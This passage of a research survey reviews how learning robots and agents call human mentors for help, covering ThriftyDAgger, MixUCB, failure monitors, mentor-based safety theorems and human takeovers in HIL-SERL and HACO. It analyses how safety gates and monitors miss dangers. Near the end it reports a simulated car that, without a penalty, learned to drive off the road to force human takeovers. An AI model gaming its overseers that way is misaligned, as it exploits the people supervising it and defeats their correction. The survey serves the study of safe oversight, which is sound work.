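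### Calling a person when the robot is unsure

The second approach keeps the learner in the real environment and saves people's time by not having them watch it constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applies this to robots that learn by copying people. A person first demonstrates the task, then takes over whenever the robot gets into trouble, and the robot learns from these corrections too. If the person had to decide when to take over, they would have to watch all the time, so the software decides when to call them, using a test, or gate, that it runs at every step.

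The gate works as follows:

1. It measures novelty. The software trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations. In a familiar state the copies choose nearly the same action, and in an unfamiliar one they disagree. The variance of their actions is the novelty score.
2. It estimates risk. A familiar state can still be difficult, as when the robot has to lower a ring over a cylinder. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from here, counting later success for less. The risk score is 1 minus this estimate.
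3. It sets thresholds from a budget. If the supervisor is willing to take calls on about 1% of steps, the software sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far score higher. The robot calls when either score is above its threshold.
4. It decides when to hand control back. The person keeps control until the robot would choose nearly the same action and the risk is below the median for visited states. This is stricter than the rule for calling, so control does not keep flipping back and forth.

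After training on the ring task in simulation, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had decided when to intervene during training. With a person on call, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. When the researchers removed the novelty test, the robot called for help about a quarter as often in its successful attempts, and it succeeded in only 12 of 20. The network did not rate unfamiliar situations as risky because its training data had included nothing like them.

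Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between calls. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 9.2 rings on average, and people intervened 7.9 times and found 33.0 pairs of cards. With the best earlier gate, the robots placed 5.1 rings, and people intervened 10.0 times and found 20.9 pairs. When people watched all three robots continuously, without the card game, the robots also placed 5.1 rings. Calling a person can therefore work better than constant watching, at least with three robots.

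A failure in this study only meant a ring in the wrong place. A robot that called for help could also wait its turn, and the robots stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 time steps. A robot rolling towards a worker can't wait for help, which affects how many machines one person can safely supervise.

The budget is also a problem because it reflects how busy the supervisor is, not how dangerous the surroundings are. Suppose 3% of steps are dangerous and they occur singly. With a 1% budget, the two tests together flag at most about 2% of steps, so at least a third of the dangerous ones go unflagged, even if both scores rank danger perfectly.

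### A guarantee on each unsupervised action

ThriftyDAgger offers no guarantee about what the robot does when it doesn't ask for help. Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) proved one in *MixUCB* for a simpler problem, the contextual bandit. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks one of a few actions and receives a reward for it. Its choice doesn't affect the next situation, so it can't get itself stuck. In one of their examples, a robot that feeds people sees a piece of food, chooses one of six ways to approach it with a fork, and either picks it up or doesn't.

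The learner keeps track of every reward formula that still fits its experience. In each situation, these formulas give a highest and a lowest plausible reward for each action. The learner considers the action whose highest plausible reward is largest. The gap between that action's highest and lowest plausible rewards, such as 0.4 for a range of 0.5 to 0.9, measures the learner's uncertainty. If the gap is at least some threshold Δ, the learner asks an expert, and otherwise it acts.

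This rule limits the damage. No action can be worth more than 0.9, the highest upper value, and the chosen action is worth at least 0.5, so it is at most 0.4 worse than the best one. In general, an action the learner takes without asking is never more than Δ worse than the best action available.

Su and colleagues consider three kinds of answer from the expert:

- The expert acts, and the learner sees the action but not the result. A doctor who takes over a case may never report how the patient did.
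- The expert acts, and the learner sees both the action and the reward.
- The expert predicts the reward of every action, which tells the learner most but takes the most work.

With the first two kinds, the expert can make mistakes but picks better actions more often than worse ones. Let c be the average reward lost when the expert acts, T the number of rounds, and d the number of features that describe a situation and an action. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner asks at most d²/Δ² times, so halving Δ allows four times as many queries. The total regret is then at most about

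c·d²/Δ² + Δ·T.

The first term is the expert's share of the regret and the second is the learner's. With a small Δ, the learner makes smaller mistakes but calls the expert more often. The best balance is a Δ of about (c·d²/T)^(1/3), which gives a total regret of about (c·d²·T²)^(1/3). Cutting the average regret per round tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds. LinUCB, a standard learner that never asks the expert, has a bound of about d√T, which grows more slowly with T. MixUCB matches that bound only if the expert is very good, with c no more than about d/√T. Asking helps mainly by limiting how bad a single action can be.

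In the experiments with simulated experts, the learners soon stopped asking. On artificial data, a learner that saw only the expert's actions stopped after about 100 of 300 rounds, and the better-informed ones stopped within 30. While acting alone, none of them had the very low average rewards that LinUCB had early on. But the two that relied on a fallible expert's choices earned less in total than LinUCB.

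The guarantee assumes that the true reward formula is among those the learner is considering. Su and colleagues used linear formulas, which add up the features with fixed weights, and these fitted the real data badly. On a set of medical images, choosing actions by the best linear reward formula earned about a tenth as much as the best linear rule for picking the action directly. If the true formula is not among those considered, the learner can have a narrow range and be confident in it, yet still be wrong.

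The thresholds were also very loose for a safety limit. In the feeding experiment, Δ was 0.5 and the reward was the chance of picking up the food, so the guarantee allowed a method that succeeds 50 percentage points less often than the best one. Rare catastrophes are even harder to rule out. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0 and a normal result scores 1. An action that causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 tries is only 0.001 worse on average than a safe one. Ruling it out would require a Δ of no more than 0.001, and the bound on queries would be 250,000 times higher than with 0.5. Guarantees specifically against catastrophes need different assumptions.

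### Learning when help is useful

A robot can also learn from experience when it is worth calling a human for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues studied this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026). Their robot maps unknown terrain, and they use "exploration" in the everyday sense of covering new ground. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can place a waypoint on the map to guide it out.

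The researchers trained the calling policy on recordings of 134 simulated missions. It earned points when the mapped area grew, earned extra points when a call led to useful help, and lost points when a call got no answer and the robot managed anyway. The software also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much more it would make with a person's help.

They compared the learned policy in simulation with three other methods: a fixed rule, a rule based on the two predictions, and a version of LinUCB. The fixed rule called the operator if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or mapped nothing new for 10 seconds. With simulated expert operators, the robot covered 232 m² using the learned policy, 224 m² using LinUCB, 219 m² using the prediction-based rule and 199 m² using the fixed rule. The learned policy also did best with simulated novices.

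Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels on objects it had detected.

| | No calls | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of calls that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

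Workload, measured with a standard questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, fell by 12 points in all. Almost two thirds of that drop came from having calls at all, since the fixed rule alone lowered the score to 43.8. The learned policy lowered it further and produced a clearer gain in ground covered. People's trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions.

A robot that gets stuck can reasonably call for help less often where a person would probably be of little use. The same habit could be dangerous if applied to safety. A robot making good progress towards a hidden drop would have no reason to call, because nothing in its training rewarded it for avoiding harm. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how many dangerous situations their policy missed, so their results show that it reduced people's workload but don't show that it protected them better.

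### When a confident robot does not call

All these gates can miss danger, and a person who relies on one is not watching when it does. In a driving simulator example from Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the supervisor saw the need to intervene. The copies of the policy still agreed closely enough that a gate based on their disagreement would not have alerted the supervisor. The same kind of gate alerted the supervisor unnecessarily on a curve that the car could handle well.

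Disagreement between copies of a learner measures how unfamiliar a state is. Copies trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, and in a common situation they will make it with high confidence. Cai and colleagues instead trained a gate on the person's own takeovers, so that it requests help when the car's action differs from what the person would probably do. This gate did 40% better than ThriftyDAgger on their measures of takeover cost and learning efficiency. But its predictions are still guesses in situations where the person has never taken over.

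Suppose a gate misses 2% of dangerous states. A warehouse robot that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 of those decisions occurs in a dangerous state, the robot meets about three dangerous states per shift, and the gate misses one about every 17 shifts. Across a fleet of 100 robots, that is almost six misses per shift.

The person's own misses come on top. If the person stops 99% of the dangers that the gate passes on, the results for 1,000 dangerous states are:

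| Gate's miss rate | Never reach the person | Reach the person but get through | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 97.0% |
| 9% | 90 | 9 | 90.1% |

The 2% gate caps the overall catch rate at 98%, even if the person watching is perfect. The gate may still be the better choice, because nobody watches perfectly for eight hours. If constant watching would lower the person's own catch rate below 97%, the gate gives more protection for much less work.

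A miss rate of 9% is realistic for current software. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that predicted 91% of failures. It raises an alarm only when both the robot's surroundings look unfamiliar and its planned actions are erratic. If a failure could endanger people, the paper suggests letting either sign trigger the alarm, which catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The 91% figure covers failures at a task, and the catch rate for real dangers could be higher or lower.

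Newer monitors miss fewer failures but can detect them late. The one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures in simulation with 3% false alarms, but typically 10 steps after the failure had begun. That is soon enough to save a botched grasp but may be too late for a collision. *Body and Soul* (2026), which studies how robots recover from errors, cites work in which early warnings did not reliably improve success with any of four kinds of intervention. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general model of task progress as its gate and tests how quickly this gate detects failures. Its main tests used only tasks in which the expert could consistently recover, so they provide little evidence about calls that come too late.

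As with a blocker, proving that a gate rarely misses takes many dangerous examples. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the gate has to catch 149 dangerous cases in a row, and for a rate below 0.1% it has to catch 2,995. The tests of the 2026 monitor on a physical robot had 11 failures in one task and 14 in the other. Even if the monitor had caught all 14, its true miss rate could have been as high as 19%.

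A gate's misses also tend to stay hidden, unlike the mistakes of a person who watches everything. If the robot doesn't call and nothing goes wrong that day, nobody labels the state, and the gate can't learn from it. Random checks hardly help when danger is rare. In the warehouse example, about two in a million of the decisions the gate lets pass are missed dangers. A person who checked 1% of these decisions would need more than 1,700 shifts to find a missed danger.

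Searching for the misses would be far quicker, and ReQueST offers a way to do it. Its highest-rated scenes show behaviour that the learner is confident about, so a gate based on doubt does not trigger there. A person could judge these scenes in advance, and the mistakes could be used to retrain both the learner and its gate. But the search can only find dangers that the world model can generate.

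## What can be proved about learners that ask for help?

A learner that can ask a mentor for help can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often. Researchers have proved several versions of this result since 2019. But the proofs assume that the mentor is reliable and always available, and some allow so many queries that the mentor would have little time between them.

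### Why a learner without help must try everything

Theorists would like a learner that eventually acts as well as possible in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that this goal is dangerous. They studied asymptotically optimal learners, whose expected future reward approaches the best they could still get from their current position, in any environment a computer could simulate. This requirement is weak, since a learner trapped in a disastrous state meets it automatically. Even so, a learner that meets it in every such environment has to keep trying every course of action.

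To see why, suppose a warehouse robot has pressed a red button ten times, with poor results, and never presses it again. There could be another world that has looked the same so far, but in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The robot can't tell which world it is in, so to be optimal in both it has to press the button again. If the result is poor again, the same argument applies to the twelfth press. The proof assumes only that the real world offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. It needs this assumption because a robot that had found such a way would have nothing to gain from the button.

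If each press has even a small fixed chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of survival falls towards zero as the number of presses grows. An unaided learner has an even chance in the Heaven or Hell problem, but here it has to keep choosing until something goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the learner will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. A capable machine can nearly always find some way to destroy itself, so one that has lost this ability has probably lost many others.

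One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. A sensible learner has to accept the same kind of doubt and give up on being optimal in every possible world.

A learner called Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero.

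A mentor of this kind needs different skills from a person who blocks actions. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to anyone. If a learner proposed such a sequence, people might not recognise the danger and so would fail to block it, but as mentors they would never demonstrate it. Cohen and colleagues accept that blocking is better where people can recognise risky actions as they come up, since it interferes less with the learner.

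### Measuring the chance of survival

A learner guaranteed to match its mentor in the long run can still cause any number of disasters along the way. Plaut and colleagues therefore built their 2024 model around the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. At each step t, the learner sees a situation x_t and either takes an action y_t or queries the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

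If π is the mentor's policy, the learner's regret over T steps is

[μ₁(x₁, π(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, π(x_T))] − [μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)].

For example, if the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the learner with probability 97%, the regret is 0.02. The aim is for this total regret to approach zero as T grows, which is much stricter than the usual aim of a low average loss per step. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

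The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer from one situation to another. For this, the model assumes "local generalisation": there is a number L such that for any two situations x and x′,

| μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

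The left side is the safety the learner loses in situation x by doing what the mentor would do in x′. If L is 0.05 and the situations are 0.1 apart, copying the mentor's action adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

The distance between situations has to reflect danger, not just appearance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. The learner needs the correct distance from its current situation to earlier ones, though it does not need to know L or how the measure works. In practice this would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and the gates that real robots use are far from perfect.

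### Why a few queries may not be enough

Local generalisation alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1, the worst possible value, if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps. In that case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

The proof constructs a world in which a mentor's answer is useful only very close to the situation where it was given. Each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and which action is safe varies independently from section to section. The danger peaks in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so neighbouring sections can have opposite right answers without violating local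 generalisation. A query in one section therefore gives the learner no information about any other.

Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. The queries reach at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the learner must guess, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and never more than 1 in 20,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

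The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong guess would do so little harm that even a learner that always guessed wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

### Conditions that make it possible

The mentor in that proof follows a policy with no overall pattern, so there is nothing to learn beyond the individual answers. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a family that the learner knows in advance, and that this family is not too flexible. One of two conditions has to hold:

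- **The family has a finite VC dimension, and situations are reasonably spread out.** The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the family contains every possible combination of answers. Take the rule "brake if a person is closer than d metres", where d is unknown. Its VC dimension is 1, because no version of the rule brakes for a distant person but not for a nearer one. "Spread out" means that no tiny range of situations can come up too often.
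- **The family has a finite Littlestone dimension.** This measures how many mistakes an opponent who picks every situation can force on even the best learner. The braking rule fails this test. The opponent can always choose a distance between those known to need braking and those known not to, then declare the learner's answer wrong.

The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy in the family. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of candidates that gave the wrong answer. At other times it picks a candidate according to the weights and finds the nearest earlier situation where the mentor took the action this candidate recommends. If that situation is too far away, the learner asks for help. Otherwise it acts.

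The random queries limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk. Suppose the learner runs for a million steps and each situation is described by a single number. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times. Each departure adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is about 1%. Over a trillion steps there would be 10,000 departures, but each would add at most 1 in 100 million, for a total of 0.01%. The risk falls because the learner sets a stricter distance limit when it expects to run for longer.

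This protection requires about 100,000 queries in the million steps and depends on local generalisation. Without local generalisation, a single departure from the mentor could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee safety under the VC condition, even when situations are well spread.

### When mistakes have lasting effects

The 2024 model scores the mentor and the learner on the same series of situations, and only on safety, so a robot can do well by avoiding every catastrophe even if it delivers no shelves. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the learner start in the same state and then reach different states through their own actions. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the learner's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner falls about one point further behind at every later step.

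Their proof is a chain of three reductions. A reduction shows how to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Standard learners find out the right answer after every step. The first reduction gives such a learner only the answers to k randomly timed queries. Its mistakes over T steps are then at most about T/k times the number it would make in k steps with constant feedback.
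2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** The learner acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in an earlier situation within a distance ε. Each mistake then adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. A mistake can cost a lot of reward if it takes the learner off the path the mentor would have followed. The safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that measure the chance of leaving this path. If the total of these chances is r and the learner can lose at most one point per step, it loses at most about T × r points.

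With the best choice of k and ε, both the number of queries and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The added risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| n | Queries in a million steps | Added risk of catastrophe | Steps needed to get the query rate down to 1% |
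|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

For n = 1, the extension needs about a third as many queries as the 2024 algorithm, but its bound on the added risk is three times as high. With n = 10, the mentor answers more than half the time and the safety guarantee is still almost worthless. At one decision a second, 10⁸ steps take about three years, and 10⁴⁴ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. The algorithm uses the same exponent to decide how often to make its random queries, so the query numbers are not just cautious upper limits.

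The cause is the number of earlier answers the learner needs in order to have one near every situation. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line fairly well, but the same spacing takes 100 points for a square and ten billion for a ten-dimensional space. A warehouse robot needs more than ten numbers to keep track of its own position, its battery, and a few shelves and people.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides making queries, it has to compute a long list of candidate policies, and it assumes that the learner can observe everything relevant about its state. They expect a set of recorded demonstrations to reduce the queries considerably, since the learner could start with much of the space already covered.

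### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that assigns a probability to each world in an infinite list of possible worlds and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. To choose an action, it takes the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds. This method does not need a measure of distance.

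The learner decides whether to ask for help by drawing a possible world and a possible mentor policy at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns them. It hands control to the mentor if the drawn policy would do better in the drawn world than the learner's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. It also hands over control if its worst-case estimate is zero whatever it does.

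In the long run, this learner does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. It can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two harmless actions, the learner comes to favour the more rewarding one.

The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a robot driving off a loading dock. With high probability, the learner will never be the first to cause it. The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't rule this world out before the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps it among the worlds it considers. The worst-case value of causing the event is therefore zero, and the learner does something else or asks the mentor. The red-button argument uses the opposite possibility to show that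 a learner that must be optimal everywhere has to try the button, in case it leads to Heaven.

The chance that the learner ever breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where β is the share of probability it takes into account, w is the probability it gave the real world at the start, and c is how probable it considered the imaginary world relative to the real one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of 99.999%.

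Nobody has to write down what counts as a catastrophe, which is an advantage over the shields and cost functions used elsewhere in safe learning. The theorem requires only that some reasonably fast program could recognise the event. But the learner avoids new events whether they are good or bad, and once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem gives no guarantee that the learner won't repeat it. Cohen and Hutter also don't show how quickly the learner's queries to the mentor become less frequent, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple lists of worlds.

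Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a learner that believes rewards could fall as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Here L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the learner has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. They prove that the learner then matches the best of several mentors at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, regardless of the number of dimensions.

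For a million steps, T^(2/3) is only 10,000, but that figure omits large factors. At step t, a random takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3), and the takeovers get longer over time. For a learner that discounts rewards by 1% per step, a mentor is still in control under the theorem's schedule about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

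The safety guarantee also makes the performance guarantee much weaker. To rule out an event, L has to be at least about 2ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. The bound on lost performance grows with L². Even an L of 1,000, enough for a program of about ten bits at best, makes that bound meaningless for the first 10²⁰ steps. The learner is impossible to compute exactly, so any real version would be an approximation without these guarantees.

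### Inferring safety from the mentor's choices

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for learners that can fall into traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward they can get. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Even if the mentor is otherwise mediocre, the learner approaches the performance of the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's performance.

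The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. If not, the learner lets the mentor act. If the mentor then takes the action the learner was unsure about, the learner rules out every hypothesis under which the mentor would never do so, and can take the action itself from then on.

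If the learner plans for roughly the next H steps, the reward it loses grows as H^(3/4) and the number of queries grows as H^(1/4). When H is a million, that gives about 32,000 points lost and 32 queries, but these figures leave out factors that are large here too. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and a mentor who takes the best action 10% of the time, those factors multiply the 32 queries by about 30,000.

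The exponent is low because the result is restricted to finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. A learner with a finite list can eventually rule out every false hypothesis, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same state twice. The true hypothesis also has to be on the list. If every hypothesis wrongly implies that the mentor sometimes drives through a certain doorway, the learner will consider the doorway safe and drive through it without asking.

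### Where would such a mentor come from?

It is a strong assumption that a human mentor never makes a catastrophic mistake. One critic of delegative reinforcement learning argued that a mentor who acts sensibly alone may not do so when a machine hands over control partway through its own plan. For example, a learner might start building a nuclear reactor and then hand control to a mentor who knows nothing about reactors. The mentor would never have started building one alone, but now has to choose the next step without knowing which steps are safe.

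Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning. A learner that copies what a sane mentor might do would then have to keep the diary too, so the mentor could read the plan before taking over. A sane mentor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the learner would not either.

The diary might help, but Kosoy offered it as an idea that still needs formal analysis. It also assumes that the explanations are accurate and that the mentor can follow them in the time available. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the same difficulty unresolved for their learner, whose mentors have to deal with whatever the other policies have already done.

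Kosoy's more general defence, given in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, is that the method is to start with whatever simplifying assumptions are needed, as long as part of the core difficulty remains, and then relax them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* took one such step. An earlier version required the mentor to choose the best action more often than any other, and this one requires only that the mentor be sane. This is a reasonable way to do theory, but the newer version still assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, which is the assumption that matters most for safety.

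Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so the mentor does not have to be perfect. This guarantee can be very weak. A mentor with a 1% error rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over 1,000 dangerous situations, so even a learner that is certain to cause one would meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid a use altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

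A learner might also correct a mentor's mistakes instead of following every answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a regret bound of about √T × log T for such a learner, compared with an ideal one that knows when to ask and how to correct the answers. If the total gain from corrections exceeds that bound, the learner does better than it would by following every answer. But the theorem assumes a limit on how much the learner can lose in one round, so it applies better to a mentor who gives mediocre advice than to one who might approve a fatal action.

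### A mentor who is always there

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers every query immediately. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that giving every deployed system its own human supervisor may be impractical, and that a system may have to stay safe while it waits for help. They ask what a learner can guarantee without a mentor if it can always choose to do nothing.

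Liaw and Plaut study a learner that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows this policy, which can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount, or abstains, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing. They assume that the reward changes gradually with distance from familiar situations, and they prove that the learner's average loss approaches zero if situations keep coming from the same source. The learner has to be cautious from the start, because if extreme situations are common enough, acting without checking on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from familiar, the learner can't find out whether acting is safe without risking disaster, and no algorithm can guarantee a low average loss.

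This removes the mentor but assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true of a robot in a busy warehouse lane.

The most obvious practical problem with using a mentor is the workload. Even with n = 1, the 2025 algorithm asks for help about once every 32 steps over a million-step run. A robot that makes one decision a second would send its mentor about 900 queries in an eight-hour shift, and each would need an answer before the next step. With n = 10, it would send more than 15,000.

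The theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues also fix the mentor's policy in advance, so it depends only on the current situation and not on how long the mentor has been working. Cohen and Hutter's model lets the mentor change over time, so it can include a person who gets tired. But the learner is then only guaranteed to do as well as the tired person, and the safety theorem doesn't cover catastrophes that person causes.

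Suppose fatigue leads a mentor to give one dangerous answer in 1,000. At 900 queries a shift, that is nearly one per shift. The 2025 algorithm cannot tell such an answer from a good one. If the situation was unfamiliar, the algorithm stores the answer and treats the same action as safe in similar situations, so the robot can repeat the mentor's single mistake each time one arises.

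## What do human takeovers do to exploration on physical machines?

The theorems about mentors assume that help arrives immediately. On a real robot, the closest thing to such a mentor is an operator who lets the robot practise and takes the controls when something goes wrong. Takeovers make learning on physical machines much faster. They probably make it safer too, but robotics researchers have rarely measured the harm, and the clearest numbers on safety come from a driving simulator.

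### Learning a task in an afternoon

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a system called HIL-SERL. With it, robot arms learned jobs such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard, using camera images and practising only on the real hardware. Training has three stages:

1. The operator steers the arm for about five minutes to record roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and from then on the robot earns a point when it completes the task and nothing otherwise.
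2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. At any step the operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in any direction, and then let go again.

The software keeps two stores of experience, called buffers. The demonstration buffer holds demonstrations and the operator's corrections. The other holds everything that happens during practice, including the corrections. Each round of training draws half its examples from each buffer, which gives the person's actions extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps and the other holds 25,000, a correction comes up about ten times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

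Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The robots then succeeded in every test attempt, usually 100 per task, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With ten times as many demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard.

The operators made long takeovers at first and short ones later. The intervention rate, the share of steps in which a person was in control, eventually fell to zero.

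Takeovers also changed where the robot explored. Luo and colleagues mapped the gripper's positions while the robot learned to insert the memory card. The positions gradually formed a funnel from the starting points to the slot. The demonstrations and corrections marked out a path, and trial and error concentrated the practice around it. A robot that stays near a demonstrated path is less likely to try something unexpected, so this narrowing may itself prevent some accidents.

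Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL on their own tasks, with average success rates from 58% to 84%. A person was in control for a third to a half of all training steps.

### Copying, penalising or rewarding

An older method, HG-DAgger (2019), also lets the operator decide when to take over, but the robot only learns to copy the corrections. Luo and colleagues gave it the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of help. The imitation baselines succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average, and HG-DAgger's intervention rate did not fall steadily. Unlike a robot that only copies, HIL-SERL's robots could improve on a clumsy correction. They finished their tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation baselines.

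RLIF (2024) treats the start of a takeover as a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid whatever led up to it. It therefore assumes less about the operator, who must step in for sensible reasons but can make poor corrections.

These choices affect what a robot can learn about danger. With RLIF, it learns to avoid situations that alarm the operator, even if nobody has defined what is dangerous. HIL-SERL's reward depends almost entirely on finishing the task, so an arm that swings past someone's face before inserting the card still earns the full point. An operator who takes over in time protects the person then, but the robot learns to keep its distance only if the correction happens to teach it that.

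In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues also relied less on the operator to prevent damage than on a low-level controller, which limits the arm's movements so that even random actions are safe enough to try. They report that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, but they give no count of collisions or near misses. They considered live corrections impractical for one task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, and let the robot practise it without them.

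### Crashes with and without a person at the wheel

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person with a steering wheel and pedals supervise a simulated car as it learned to reach its destination through traffic, cones and warning triangles. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the simulator. It learns to rate the person's action above the car's whenever the person takes over, and it encourages the car to vary its actions the rest of the time.

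The car had about 30 safety violations on average over the whole of training, roughly a hundredth of the number for standard reinforcement learners. This is strong evidence that a person at the wheel makes exploration safer, at least in a simulator, though 30 violations would be far too many on a real road. The person may have caught fewer than 99% of the dangerous attempts, because a car with a human copilot also learns faster and so makes fewer of them. If it made a tenth as many and the person caught 90% of those, the result would be the same.

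HACO has to penalize takeovers because the car can otherwise learn to exploit them. Without a penalty, the car learned, for example, to drive off the road when it was near the edge, which forced the person to take over. The person got tired, and the car did not learn to drive alone.

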